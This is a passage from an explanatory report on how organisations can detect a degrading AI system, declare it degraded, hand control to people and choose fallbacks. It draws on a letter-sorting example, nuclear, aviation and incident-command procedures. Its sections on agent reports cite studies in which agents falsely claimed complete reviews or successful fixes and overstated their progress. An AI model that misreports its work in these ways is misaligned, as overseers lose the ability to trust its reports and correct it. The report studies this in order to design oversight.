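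team error = E[(1 − r(x)) × 1(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x) × 1(m ≠ y)]

The model's answer is h(x), the person's answer is m, and r(x) equals 1 when the rejector passes the case to the person. The term 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so each case counts the error of whoever decided it. The best rejector passes a case to the person whenever the person is more likely to be right than the model. For example, clerks should sort the benefits letters if they get 97 per cent right and the sorter gets 90 per cent, but the sorter should keep the street light letters if it gets 99 per cent of those right.

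This count of errors changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimise directly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proposed a smoother quantity to minimise instead, which leads to the same best solution. Their method treats "pass it on" as one more label.

Learning to defer needs a record of how people decided similar cases, so the rejector reflects how good they were at the time. If the clerks have since lost practice, the rejector will keep sending them letters that the sorter now handles better.

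### Why the number of handovers may not change

Suppose the sorter keeps 900 of 1,000 letters and hands the 100 with the lowest confidence to clerks. At launch, it sends 3 per cent of the letters it keeps, or 27, to the wrong team. After the heating allowance arrives, it sends 10 per cent, or 90, to the wrong team. If its confidence has not changed, it still hands over 100 letters, so the clerks see their usual workload. Nobody checks the 63 extra misrouted letters before they reach a team.

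This can happen because the model that sorts the letters also produces the confidence score. A letter about the heating allowance might mention a landlord and a late payment, which the sorter has learned to associate with rents, so it sends the letter to the rents team with high confidence. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right in 90 per cent of the cases where its confidence is 90 per cent. If the sorter had stayed calibrated, it would have become less confident as it got worse. More letters would have fallen below the level, and the centre could have used the rise in handovers as a trigger. But calibration on last year's letters may not carry over to this year's.

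According to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), when the data change, a model with a confidence threshold may abstain too often or answer cases unlike any it was trained on. The service centre would soon notice too many abstentions because the clerks' queue would grow, but it would have no such sign if the model wrongly kept letters. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* adds that even a threshold that works smoothly can stop reflecting the evidence when some of it is missing.

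Statistical guarantees do not solve this problem. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains *conformal risk control*, which uses past cases to set a threshold that keeps expected loss below a chosen limit. The method assumes *exchangeability*, roughly that old and new cases could swap places without changing any probabilities. Drift breaks this assumption, and the guarantee then lapses without warning.

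The clerks can't detect the decline from the handed-over letters either, because those letters are not a random sample. They are the sorter's 100 hardest letters, and the new errors are among the other 900. The centre therefore still has to check a random sample of the letters that the sorter keeps.

### Overconfidence about finished work

A language model can also estimate in words how likely its work is to be right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that usually require changes to several files. One agent wrote a solution, and a second agent, built on the same model, reviewed it and estimated the probability that it was correct.

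| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates were too high, and the AUC, which is 0.5 for a coin toss, shows that they also barely distinguished good solutions from bad ones. Scaling them down would correct only the first problem. In these standard reviews, 72 per cent of the estimates for failed solutions were 70 per cent or higher, so a rule that accepted every solution at or above that level would have let most failures through.

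Kaddour and colleagues also asked the models for estimates during the work. Confidence fell in 71 per cent of tasks with GPT-5.2-Codex and 97 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5, but it fell by about as much when the work succeeded as when it failed, so the drop was no use as a warning of failure.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs cut the share of failed solutions with a high estimate to 45 per cent, at a little over twice the cost per review. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad solutions. The other two models lowered theirs more for bad ones, though 100 tasks were too few to rule out chance. Agreement between models was a poor safeguard. Before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome for 87 per cent of tasks, and only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the exact figures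 may be out of date.

### Long inputs and long tasks

The dialogue experiments described earlier found that accuracy can fall within 20 turns while the replies stay coherent. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research projects, gives an example from a much longer task. An agent was working on a *replay buffer*, the store of past experience from which a learning program trains. After more than 5,000 messages, it predicted that the program's scores would improve substantially, but they stayed near zero. About 2,000 messages later, it said its set-up was in a "strong state" when the average score was about 17, against 3,395 for the baseline method. The agent made each statement after changing the code or launching a job, never after running a test. This is only one transcript, but the paper reports subtler versions of the same behaviour in many others.

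Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents built on 12 models large sets of files to review, for example in a security audit of a billing service. The files never exceeded the amount of text the model could process at once, but the agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. The test was lenient, since a file counted as read if the agent read one line unique to it. In 17.8 per cent of the runs that passed, the agent still read less than half of the lines.

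Agents read the smallest share of the material in the two scenarios with the most text. The scenarios also differed in subject and file type, so this is only weak evidence that length caused the gaps.

### Reports of success on unfinished or failed work

An unfinished review does much less harm if the agent reports that it is unfinished. Smyth and colleagues asked for an account of how each agent had scoped its review, and the account was misleading for 80.4 per cent of the incomplete reviews. The agent claimed to have read everything in 52.8 per cent of the incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in another 27.5 per cent. This count requires no judgement about whether an agent meant to mislead.

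The reports were therefore almost worthless as evidence of completeness. Of the 1,140 runs, 988 ended without an admission that files were missing, and 622 of those reviews were incomplete. That is 63 per cent, barely below the 68 per cent for all runs. Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of them, against 32.4 per cent for agents that had touched every file. These rates don't describe ordinary work, because the five scenarios were deliberately demanding. Simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

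Agents' reports are also unreliable in ordinary work, though the failures are less dramatic. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found that 37.24 per cent contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69.3 per cent had overstated success. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed an error about missing database tables, but its code discarded every instruction for creating the tables because each one began with a comment. The user found out only after restarting the server. Resolving such a problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns.

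In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that agents from eight model families failed in 1,730 of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents falsely announced success in 45 per cent of the failures in airline tasks and 47 per cent in retail, but in only 3 per cent in telecoms. In the telecoms tasks, a simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. This may explain the difference, but Advani can't establish the cause because only one domain allowed such checks.

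### Asking for help

An agent that is stuck could ask for help before it has anything to misreport. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gave agents incomplete or ambiguous instructions and scored them on the share of their questions that were relevant and the share of the missing information they asked about. When the agents had to decide for themselves whether to ask, no model recovered more than a fraction of the performance it had with full instructions. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on this score improved both its questions and its results, which suggests that the weakness isn't permanent.

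Missing permissions are a more obvious obstacle. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, blocked otherwise solvable programming repairs, for example by making the source files read-only. Agents built on eight models had 80 steps for each task. Where only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agents had collected enough evidence of this in 98.6 per cent of runs, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0 per cent of runs used all 80 steps.

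That figure fell to 6.7 per cent when Chen and colleagues gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a human and instructions for using it. The agents did not collect the evidence any sooner, but many more of them acted on it. Needless requests were rare. Of roughly 1,600 runs in which a retry or two would have cleared the fault, ten ended with a request for help and no repair.

The tool did little for models that seldom used it. Qwen3-Coder-30B filed a request in only 19.7 per cent of the runs that needed outside help. Chen and colleagues therefore tested this model with an external monitor that tracked visible errors and, when they matched a known pattern, reminded the agent to review what work was still possible. On a new set of tasks, accepted requests rose from 16.3 to 42.5 per cent of blocked runs. The share of repairs that succeeded after a script removed the obstacle rose from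 7.6 to 21.8 per cent.

All these obstacles produce error messages, but a sorter that slowly gets worse at its job receives none. An agent that reliably reports a locked file may therefore still fail to report its own drift.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) separates the risk that a model pursues the wrong goal from the risk that it understands the task but makes mistakes. To avoid the wrong goal, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. To limit the effect of mistakes, it should control side effects, express uncertainty and stay within its bounds. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* adds that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in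 the details while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. In August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude models to meet high standards of honesty and not to undermine human oversight, which would rarely permit a false claim of success. It generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but says that rules make more sense when errors are so severe that predictability becomes critical, or when individual judgement may not be robust enough.

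A model that may be degrading seems to fit that exception, because its judgement of its own work may be impaired too. Such norms are also not formal triggers, since the model has to decide when it is unsure or stuck. An operator who wants a handover after three failed attempts should put that rule into the software around the model.

Both companies present these documents as statements of intent, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match them. The tests by Smyth and colleagues give some idea of the gap between intent and behaviour. The three Claude models gave misleading reports on between 59 and 83 per cent of their incomplete reviews, and the three versions of GPT-5.6 did so on between 90 and 96 per cent.

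### What a handover message should contain

When an agent stops, someone has to continue from its message. Chen and colleagues check whether the message describes the obstacle, the agent's progress, the help it needs, and the condition under which work can resume. They had another model rate 3,149 requests for help, and 35.7 per cent gave an incomplete account of progress, while nearly all fully described the other three. The next person can often work out the obstacle from an error message, but not which repairs the agent had already made or tested.

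Imagine that the service centre uses an agent to find 240 misdirected letters about the heating allowance, move them to the benefits team and update the residents' records. Partway through, the agent loses access to the archive. A useful message would cover these points:

| Part | What the next person needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Work done | Finished items, and how the agent checked them | Moved 180 letters and compared 20 of them with the archive |
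| Work not done | Remaining items, and the obstacle | 60 letters are still in the archive, which refused access twice |
| State changed | Every lasting change, and how to reverse it | Changed 12 addresses and saved the old ones in the log |
| Doubts | Places where the result may be wrong | 15 of the moved letters also mention rent and may belong to the housing team |
| Help needed | The request, and a sign that work can resume | A supervisor needs to restore access, and work can resume when the archive opens |

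Agents often misreport their work, so the agent should not be the only source for this message. Software can fill in the completed work and the changes from its own log, and the agent can add its doubts. The monitor that Chen and colleagues tested did part of this by offering the agent a form that already listed the errors and the commands the agent had tried. Nobody has tested the full arrangement.

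### Self-report and independent monitoring

Self-reports can still help an organisation detect a decline if it counts how often agents report failure. In Advani's data, agents reported that they could not complete the task in 753 conversations, or 7.6 per cent of the total. If failures doubled and agents reported the same share of them, that figure would rise to about 15 per cent. The increase would be a clear signal even though agents would still report success in many failed conversations, but it depends on agents detecting the new failures. An agent can detect a refused permission, but a sorter that has never learned about the heating allowance would not detect the resulting errors.

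An independent monitor should therefore rely on evidence other than the agent's own account. A second language model may still rely on that account. Advani had five models judge whether the customer-service agents had succeeded, and none reached an AUC above 0.65, because they took confident closing words as a sign of success. A simple statistical classifier, trained on word patterns in conversations with known outcomes, reached 0.83. But it needs labelled examples from the same kind of work, and it can also drift.

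Yang and colleagues got better results with a detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, that checks each claim in a report against the log of what the agent did. It scored 93 per cent on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model given only a simple question. This is compatible with Advani's result because the model was newer and the question was easier. Checking the log can reveal that an agent never ran a test, but the log may not record whether the customer got the refund.

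A system's report of trouble should therefore count for more than its report that all is well. An organisation can treat a report of trouble as it would a concern raised by a member of staff. A report that all is well should never cancel an alarm from another source. At the service centre, a clerk keeps checking the random sample of letters whatever confidence the sorter reports.

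## Who declares a degraded state, and how is control handed over?

A signal has no effect until someone acts on it. To end the undeclared handover at the service centre, someone with the authority to do so must declare the sorter degraded and name who controls the queue from then on. The best-developed procedures for this come from nuclear power, flight training and emergency response, and were not designed for AI.

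### Nuclear operability determinations

The licence of a US nuclear power station lists equipment that has to work for the reactor to run safely, such as the diesel generators that supply emergency power. If a generator shows signs of trouble, somebody has to decide whether the station can still rely on it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this decision an *operability determination*. Its guide for inspectors, the NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), describes how a station should make one:

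1. The operating crew assesses the equipment continuously, through inspection rounds, log readings, alarms and periodic tests.
2. When the crew finds a problem, it assesses without undue delay whether the effect on the equipment's safety function is more than trivial.
3. If it is, a licensed senior operator on the current shift decides whether there is reasonable assurance that the equipment can still perform that function. Engineers may prepare the analysis, but the operator has to approve it.
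4. The operator declares the equipment operable or inoperable, and the station records the reasons in enough detail for another expert to follow them.
5. If the station no longer meets a condition of its licence, it must shut down the reactor or take the remedial actions that the licence permits, as the NRC's *operability guidance* explains. Any deadline for those actions runs from the declaration.

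The NRC recognises no state between operable and inoperable. An operator with incomplete information must collect the missing information and then decide promptly. At the service centre, by contrast, the sorter spent weeks in a state that nobody had named.

The NRC presumes that equipment is operable until there is evidence that it isn't, and a question or a concern is not enough to change that. ISO/IEC takes the opposite default for AI systems and treats an uncertain state as unsafe. The NRC's default is easier to work with, but it depends on regular tests that could show the equipment is inoperable. If nobody tests an AI system, there is little reason to presume that it works.

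The NRC also requires staff to attribute odd pump test data to the pump, not the measuring instrument, when the cause is unclear. Unless the instrument is obviously faulty, they must declare the pump inoperable before recalibrating the instrument and repeating the test. By the same rule, a manager whose daily samples had set off the sorter's trigger would have to declare the sorter degraded before asking for a fresh sample.

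The definition of "operable" assumes that an emergency happens, so an operator may not call a generator operable on the grounds that an emergency is unlikely. This rule makes sense for equipment that mostly stands idle, but it doesn't suit an office. The sorter works all day, so the service centre can weigh probabilities and costs as it would for any other decision.

Equipment may still count as operable when a failure has become more likely, as long as confidence in it stays high, so a slow decline could pass one small change at a time. In one of the NRC's examples, a generator bearing is warmer than usual during a test, and the operator decides the generator is operable. An inspector could challenge this with evidence the operator had missed, such as a temperature trend across earlier tests. Under the NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments*, in effect since January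 2026, inspectors review at least 15 such decisions a year at a site with one reactor, with between five and six hours for each.

The clerk's early hour would also fail the NRC's test. People may stand in for an automatic function only temporarily, and only after the station has written a procedure and trained them on it. If the function protects a safety limit, the station may not use the fact that people are doing the equipment's work by hand as grounds for counting it as operable.

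### The pilots' exchange of controls

In a training aircraft, the instructor and the student can both reach the controls, so each may believe the other is flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration attributed numerous accidents to this kind of misunderstanding and recommended a fixed exchange of words in its *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995).

The instructor and student agree on the procedure in a briefing before the flight. To hand over, the instructor says, "You have the flight controls." The student answers, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats the first sentence. The instructor also looks to check that the student has the controls. When handing them back, the student keeps flying until the instructor has confirmed, so someone always has the controls, though both may briefly have their hands on them.

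In an emergency, the instructor takes the controls and calmly announces it, without waiting for an answer. The student then has to let go. The FAA warns that anxious students can be incredibly strong, and that an instructor gains nothing by fighting one for the aircraft. Letting go is difficult for more experienced pilots too. *You have the flight controls*, published by AOPA, the US aircraft owners' and pilots' association, describes a practical exam in which the candidate's hands and feet crept back to the controls while the writer was flying.

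The service centre could have the same trouble. If the shift lead starts sorting by hand while the sorter is still moving letters between queues, she will find letters where she didn't put them. She shouldn't rely on the sorter to acknowledge a handover, so she needs a check like the instructor's glance, such as watching the queue for five minutes to make sure that the sorter's labels no longer move anything.

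Pilots also distinguish between flying the aircraft and being in charge of it. SPHAIR's *Change of Controls*, from a Swiss pilot training programme, warns that handing over the controls does not hand over command. The pilot in command can let somebody else fly and take the controls back at any time. Similarly, a clerk can control the sorting while the operations manager stays responsible for it.

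The FAA calls its procedure proven, but the 1995 circular includes no accident figures from before and after the procedure was introduced. The FAA still recommends the exchange in its flying handbook, though the AOPA writer often sees pilots get it wrong. The exchange takes so little effort that it is still worth copying.

### Transfer of command in incident management

A wildfire can outlast any one person's shift, so command of the response has to change hands. US emergency services use the Incident Command System, a standard way to organise a response under one incident commander or a joint command. *Transfer of Command*, from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), says the people involved must clearly state and record when command passes. They should do it face to face if possible. FEMA's *Lesson 7 Overview* adds that everyone working on the incident should be told the date and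 time the transfer takes effect.

The outgoing commander briefs the incoming one on the state of the incident, the objectives, who is doing what, which resources are on their way, and how the incident is likely to develop, including any concerns. A standard form holds this information so people can find it during the incident and afterwards. A shift lead who takes over the sorter's queue in week six would need a similar briefing.

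Google adapted the system for failures in its software. In Google's *incident management guide*, an incident commander coordinates the response, with separate roles for an operations lead and a communications lead, who keeps everybody else informed. Google's *Managing Incidents* calls for a "clear, live handoff" and says the commander's most important duty is to keep a shared, constantly updated document about the incident. Most teams use Google Docs for this, but the engineers who maintain Google Docs use a different product so that they don't depend on the software they are trying to fix. The service centre should likewise keep its log outside the software that runs the queue.

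The three procedures have different strengths, as the table shows.

| | Operability determination | Exchange of flight controls | Transfer of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named person** | The senior operator who decides | The pilot who is flying | The incoming commander |
| **Acknowledgement** | The operator approves the written decision, and the crew keeps track of the equipment's status | Spoken in three steps, with a visual check | A briefing, face to face if possible |
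| **Time** | Deadlines run from the declaration | The moment of the spoken reply | An effective date and time that everyone is told |
| **Record** | Written reasons for the decision | None | A briefing form or a shared document |

Only the nuclear procedure requires someone to decide whether anything is wrong. The other two start when people already know that control has to pass to someone else. An organisation whose AI system is slowly degrading most needs a rule that requires this decision, and it needs the acknowledgement and the record once someone has made it.

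### What proposals for AI leave open

The simplest proposal is for industrial plants, such as the chemical plant where an AI system adjusts a distillation column. The operator at the control desk would have standing permission to declare an AI emergency and start the fallback when an agreed trigger fires, without waiting for an AI team at another site. The shift supervisor would decide how long to keep the AI system off, perhaps between 24 and 72 hours, and whether to shut the column down. Security staff would investigate but could not veto an urgent safety decision. No plant has reported a test of this arrangement.

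The plan suits a fault that shows up within one shift. If the AI system's advice gets slightly worse every month, no operator sees enough of the decline to call it an emergency. The time limit is also a poor fit, because the plan would require a new decision on the third day, while engineers may need weeks to retrain a model that has drifted.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes that developers of the most capable AI models prepare a graded set of restrictions for models already in use, to prevent catastrophic harm. A developer could block certain users, limit how often people can use the model, remove features, forbid high-stakes uses, or shut the model down. Some restrictions would start automatically, and people could start others by hand even when no threshold had been reached. The plan works only while the developer controls access, so it does not cover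 models that anyone can download.

O'Brien and colleagues want each developer to decide in advance who may order a restriction, but they leave how to divide that authority outside their paper's scope. They do mention one model for sharing it, the *Andon cord* in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line.

One of their invented scenarios shows how a trigger can miss a gradual fault. A model starts to give irrelevant answers in about 15 per cent of cases, later rising to 30 per cent. Other software processes most of the answers, so people see only about a tenth of the bad ones. A 3 per cent limit on answers that users mark as unsatisfactory then cuts off most customers, and the head of the security team orders a full shutdown while the senior managers are asleep. If the limit applies to all answers and users mark every bad one they see, the model has to be wrong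 30 per cent of the time to reach it. A model that stayed at 15 per cent would draw complaints about 1.5 per cent of its answers and never reach the limit.

O'Brien and colleagues say they don't know how to assess deployed models for risks that never register as a clear incident, or whether restrictions would help against them. They have broad social harms in mind, but a slow loss of accuracy poses the same problem. A supplier with thousands of customers might also see nothing unusual in its own data when the sorter gets worse for one city, as it did with the heating allowance. The supplier's plan would then never start, so the service centre needs its own.

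In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) combine eight criteria to decide when an AI incident should be escalated internationally. These include whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it can be undone. They used the criteria to sort ten incidents into three categories: five called for international coordination, two for an alert that shares information and three for no international response. They assessed the incidents themselves and concede that other people might have judged some cases differently.

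Gomez and colleagues' most useful finding here concerns *standing conditions*, harms that continue at a low level across many people with no clear beginning or end, such as psychological harm from talking to chatbots. Rules designed to detect single events handle these harms badly. If the harm always meets the criteria, the alarm never stops and becomes meaningless, and if it never meets them, nobody escalates it. Gomez and colleagues therefore let assessors group small incidents with a shared cause and judge the group as a whole. Their reported results are not entirely consistent, because they say that grouping caught two cases at the severity stage but also that neither case reached the required level in any single category of harm.

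For the longer term, they propose a tolerance, so that an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm would trigger a response. They admit that this requires agreed categories of harm and continuous data. Developers hold most of that data and have the least incentive to report it. The framework also starts too late for an organisation like the service centre, because a misdirected letter about a heating allowance will never need international coordination. Nor do the criteria specify who inside the organisation should speak up first.

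The nuclear procedure suggests a way to fill this gap, because some of its checks are done on schedule, whether or not there is a problem. An organisation could require a named person to sign a monthly decision on whether its AI system is fit for use or degraded, with the latest error sample shown next to the figure from launch. This idea is untested, but it would make somebody look at the trend even if no trigger had fired and no clerk had complained.

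### A model declaration

The example declaration below combines parts of these procedures, and no organisation has tested it. It applies the opening section's rule of more than ten misdirected letters in a sample of 100 on each of two consecutive days. The people and figures are invented.

| Field | Entry for the service centre's sorter |
|---|---|
| **Time** | Tuesday 13 October, 11:40. Takes effect at 12:00. |
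| **Scope** | All incoming letters, whatever label the sorter gives them. Letters misdirected since the start of September need a separate search. |
| **Reason** | The samples on Monday and Tuesday contained 12 and 14 misdirected letters, and the limit is ten. Many of them mention the heating allowance. Cause not yet confirmed. |
| **Who holds control** | Joan Pike, shift lead, who said at 11:45 that she had the queue. Martin Dowd takes over at 16:00 after a briefing. |
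| **Mode** | Manual sorting. The sorter still labels letters for comparison, but its labels no longer move them. Pike watched the queue at 12:05 to check. |
| **Who was told** | The clerks, in person. The heads of the eight teams and the operations manager, who all confirmed. The supplier, by email, no reply yet. |
| **Next review** | Wednesday 14 October, 12:00, by the operations manager. |

To limit which letters are sorted by hand, the centre could use a test that does not depend on the sorter, such as a search for the word "heating". If it instead used the sorter's labels to pick out the benefits letters, where mistakes do the most harm, any that the sorter had wrongly labelled as rent would stay with the sorter.

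The reason given for the declaration should describe what staff observed and keep any explanation separate. If staff confidently name the wrong cause in the first hour, they could send engineers to look in the wrong place, and may find the claim hard to withdraw later. Writing "cause not yet confirmed" also lets the shift lead declare a degraded state without first diagnosing a model she cannot inspect.

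The "who was told" entry lists people who confirmed separately from people who were only sent a message. A team that still believes the sorter controls the queue may report strays to the wrong person or forward them again without telling anyone.

### Front-line or central authority

The people closest to the work can act fastest, and they see the content. The NRC gives the decision to an operator on shift, even when engineers elsewhere have prepared the analysis. Amazon has extended the Andon cord to customer service, where support agents can flag a defective product or pull it from sale, according to O'Brien and colleagues. If the service centre had adopted such a rule, the first worried clerk could have started a check of the sorter in week two.

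Central staff can see slow or scattered faults better than the front line can. For example, no single user could have seen the pattern behind Anthropic's 2025 routing error. Central staff can also compare months of data, and they know about changes that the front line doesn't know about, such as a new model version. However, they may be slow to act, and they may be responsible for the project's success, which gives them a reason to delay declaring a degraded state.

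A procedure can combine these strengths if more people can declare a degraded state than can end one. The shift lead and the analyst who watches the error chart could each declare the sorter degraded, while only the operations manager could declare it fit again. The NRC's arrangement for disagreements would also help. Anyone who wants to overturn a declaration should bring evidence that the person who made it did not have.

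Letting many people declare a degraded state is riskier when the fallback itself is dangerous. Almost any clerk can safely stop a sorter, but a junior operator who has never run a distillation column by hand should probably pass the decision to the shift supervisor, unless a physical limit is close. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about models built into other companies' products, where a shutdown could break services that people rely on for their safety.

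### The cost of a false declaration

Teams should "declare incidents early and often", according to Google's *Incident Response*, which is good advice if a false declaration is cheap. At the service centre it is fairly expensive, given the costs and practised clerks assumed earlier. When the sorter is misdirecting 15 per cent of letters, each day of hand sorting saves £1,400. When the sorter is at its normal error rate of 5 per cent, a day of needless hand sorting costs £600, and switching over and back costs another £4,000. A false declaration that lasts one day therefore costs £4,600, about as much as declaring three days late.

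Most of that cost comes from switching, so the centre can declare early if the first state it declares doesn't require a switch. The shift lead could declare the sorter *under check* and take charge of the question herself during the hour-long check of raw outputs described earlier. The graded restrictions in *Deployment corrections* likewise set a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for a shutdown.

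Great Circle's *When declaring an incident becomes everyone's favorite workaround* warns that teams may declare an incident because it is the easiest way to get staff or cooperation from other departments. The post suggests reviewing the last dozen or so incidents and asking whether each was really an emergency. It also describes Google's Code Yellow and Code Red, which are formal ways to prioritize a serious problem that isn't an incident. A slow decline is often closer to that kind of problem than to an emergency, because it needs attention from several departments but can wait until tomorrow.

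### Fear of blame

The clerk has a good reason to stay silent, because declaring that the sorter is failing would also reveal that she has been re-sorting the queue for weeks without permission. Managers have reasons too, since a declaration may upset customers, breach a contract or embarrass whoever bought the system. O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to face similar reputational, financial and legal harm, and fear that competitors who ignore a danger will gain by doing so.

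An organisation could promise not to discipline anyone for a workaround that they report in a declaration. Gomez and colleagues point to international aviation rules that require blame-free investigations of near misses, but do not measure whether this increases reporting. Staff would find the promise hard to believe if managers held the number of declarations against a team.

It also helps to record decisions not to declare a degraded state, so that others can review them. NRC inspectors can review determinations that equipment is operable as well as those that it is not, so an operator can't avoid scrutiny by always finding it operable. At the service centre, a shift lead who receives a concern and decides to leave the sorter running would write down the time, the sample she read and her reasons. Not declaring would then no longer be the safest choice for her career, because the decision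 would be on record under her name.

### Provisional declarations

Some of these drawbacks are smaller if a declaration is provisional and lapses unless somebody confirms it. A shift lead may be more willing to act if a manager will review the decision the next day, and a false alarm can't keep clerks sorting by hand for a month.

The NRC's earlier guidance, *Operability Det Process* (2005), had a two-stage version of this, with an immediate determination and a prompt one. The NRC's *Change Notice 19-032* (2019) removed both categories, and the 2019 text was still current in the agency's list of manual chapters in July 2026. Operators now make one decision on the information they have and change it if new evidence contradicts it.

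A lapse is dangerous because it restores the AI system's authority by default, so control again changes hands without anyone deciding that it should. If the operations manager is ill on Wednesday and nobody confirms the declaration, the sorter regains its authority at noon with the fault unrepaired, and the clerks may not notice for days.

It would be safer to require a decision by the deadline. If the operations manager has not confirmed or ended the declaration by Wednesday noon, the decision passes to her deputy, and the clerks keep sorting by hand until the manager or deputy has signed. Ending the fallback then takes the same steps as starting it, just as a student pilot returns the controls with the same words the instructor used to hand them over.

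A declaration based only on someone's concern can be easier to end than one based on a fixed trigger, because a sample of 100 outputs may show within an hour that the sorter is fine. Ending one based on a fixed trigger requires evidence that the error rate has come down. At a chemical plant where a tired crew is running a column by hand, staying in manual mode until a manager replies could itself cause an accident. The declaration there should name in advance a second safe state, such as a controlled shutdown, to use if nobody has decided by the deadline.

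## What runs in the AI system's place, and when may it return?

When a declaration puts a shift lead in charge of 1,000 letters, the letters still need to be sorted. The organisation must have prepared a fallback that can do this work, and a badly prepared one can do more harm than the degraded AI system.

Ideally, the service becomes slower or less capable but stays safe, which engineers call *graceful degradation*. A brittle system, by contrast, works fully until it suddenly fails. In *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations*, Edwards and Lee review research on air traffic control and adopt a definition under which the whole system, people as well as machines, must stay safe after a fault until demand has fallen to a level that its reduced capability can handle.

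Organisations easily forget to reduce demand when people take over from an AI system. Automation lets air traffic controllers handle more aircraft than they could by hand, so Edwards and Lee doubt that a controller could safely take over all of them if the automation degraded. An office that has doubled its caseload since it bought an AI system has the same problem.

### Six kinds of fallback

An organisation can choose from six broad kinds of fallback, which take progressively more authority away from the AI system. The more drastic ones are not always safer.

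The mildest fallback is a narrower scope, such as the earlier arrangement in which people sort only the letters about benefits. To choose the boundary, the service centre would need a recent error rate for each kind of letter. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests a lower speed, a smaller workspace or a ban on skills that rely on a faulty sensor, always with an explicit boundary. A narrower scope is dangerous when the fault also affects the work the system still does and nobody has checked. Regulators can also impose a narrower scope. In November 2026, California barred the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, from its freeways, as KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports. Waymo said the stoppage followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

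With *human approval*, the AI system proposes an action and a person must agree before anything happens. Reviewers need time to read each case and access to the original documents as well as the proposal. If they approve everything, the organisation has added a delay and a false sense of safety. If they are careful but too few, cases pile up, which is dangerous when a case is urgent.

Going back to an earlier version of the model takes little staff time if someone has kept a working copy with its settings, or the supplier still offers it. This helps only if the newer version caused the problem. OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update this way, but last year's sorter would not handle the heating allowance any better than this year's. Going back can also restore a security flaw that the update fixed.

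A simpler system, such as a list of rules, is easier to inspect and test. The centre could send every letter containing the word "heating" to the benefits team, and letters that match no rule to a clerk. In its design guidance, Microsoft recommends falling back to an older technology, a simpler version of the same model or a person. It warns that a fallback can come too late to help, or leave users unsure how to take over and what to do next. Rules also go out of date, and people tend to neglect a system that runs only in emergencies.

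Full manual work requires enough people who regularly practise the job and have access to the files and software that the AI system used. It is dangerous when they have more work than they can handle or have lost the skill to do it.

The last option is to stop. The organisation needs to know what happens to the work left undone, since a benefits office that stops making payments may leave people without money for food. Stopping can also be physically dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a robot balancing, supporting a person or holding something hot or fragile. Such a robot may need to put down its load, hold still in a stable position or retreat slowly before anyone cuts its power.

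Braking isn't always a safe fallback, even for a car. Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't continue. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, stress that this state can still be too risky to count as safe. In an earlier simulation of a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street, several of them found that braking in a straight line with another car behind was unsafe under their assumptions.

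### Run-time assurance

For some physical systems, engineers can automate the switch to a fallback and show in advance that it will happen in time. This approach is called *run-time assurance*. Its best-known form, the *simplex* design, has three parts. A complex controller, such as a learned model, normally runs the machine because it performs best, although nobody can verify everything it might do. Engineers have verified that a second, much simpler baseline controller can keep the machine safe. A monitor repeatedly checks the machine's state and switches to the baseline controller before the machine reaches a state where that controller could no longer prevent harm.

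The monitor doesn't need to establish whether the complex controller has made a good decision. It only has to establish whether the baseline controller could recover from it. Take a warehouse robot that drives towards a wall at its top speed, with a baseline controller that can only brake. The complex controller may stay in charge as long as

*d* > *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

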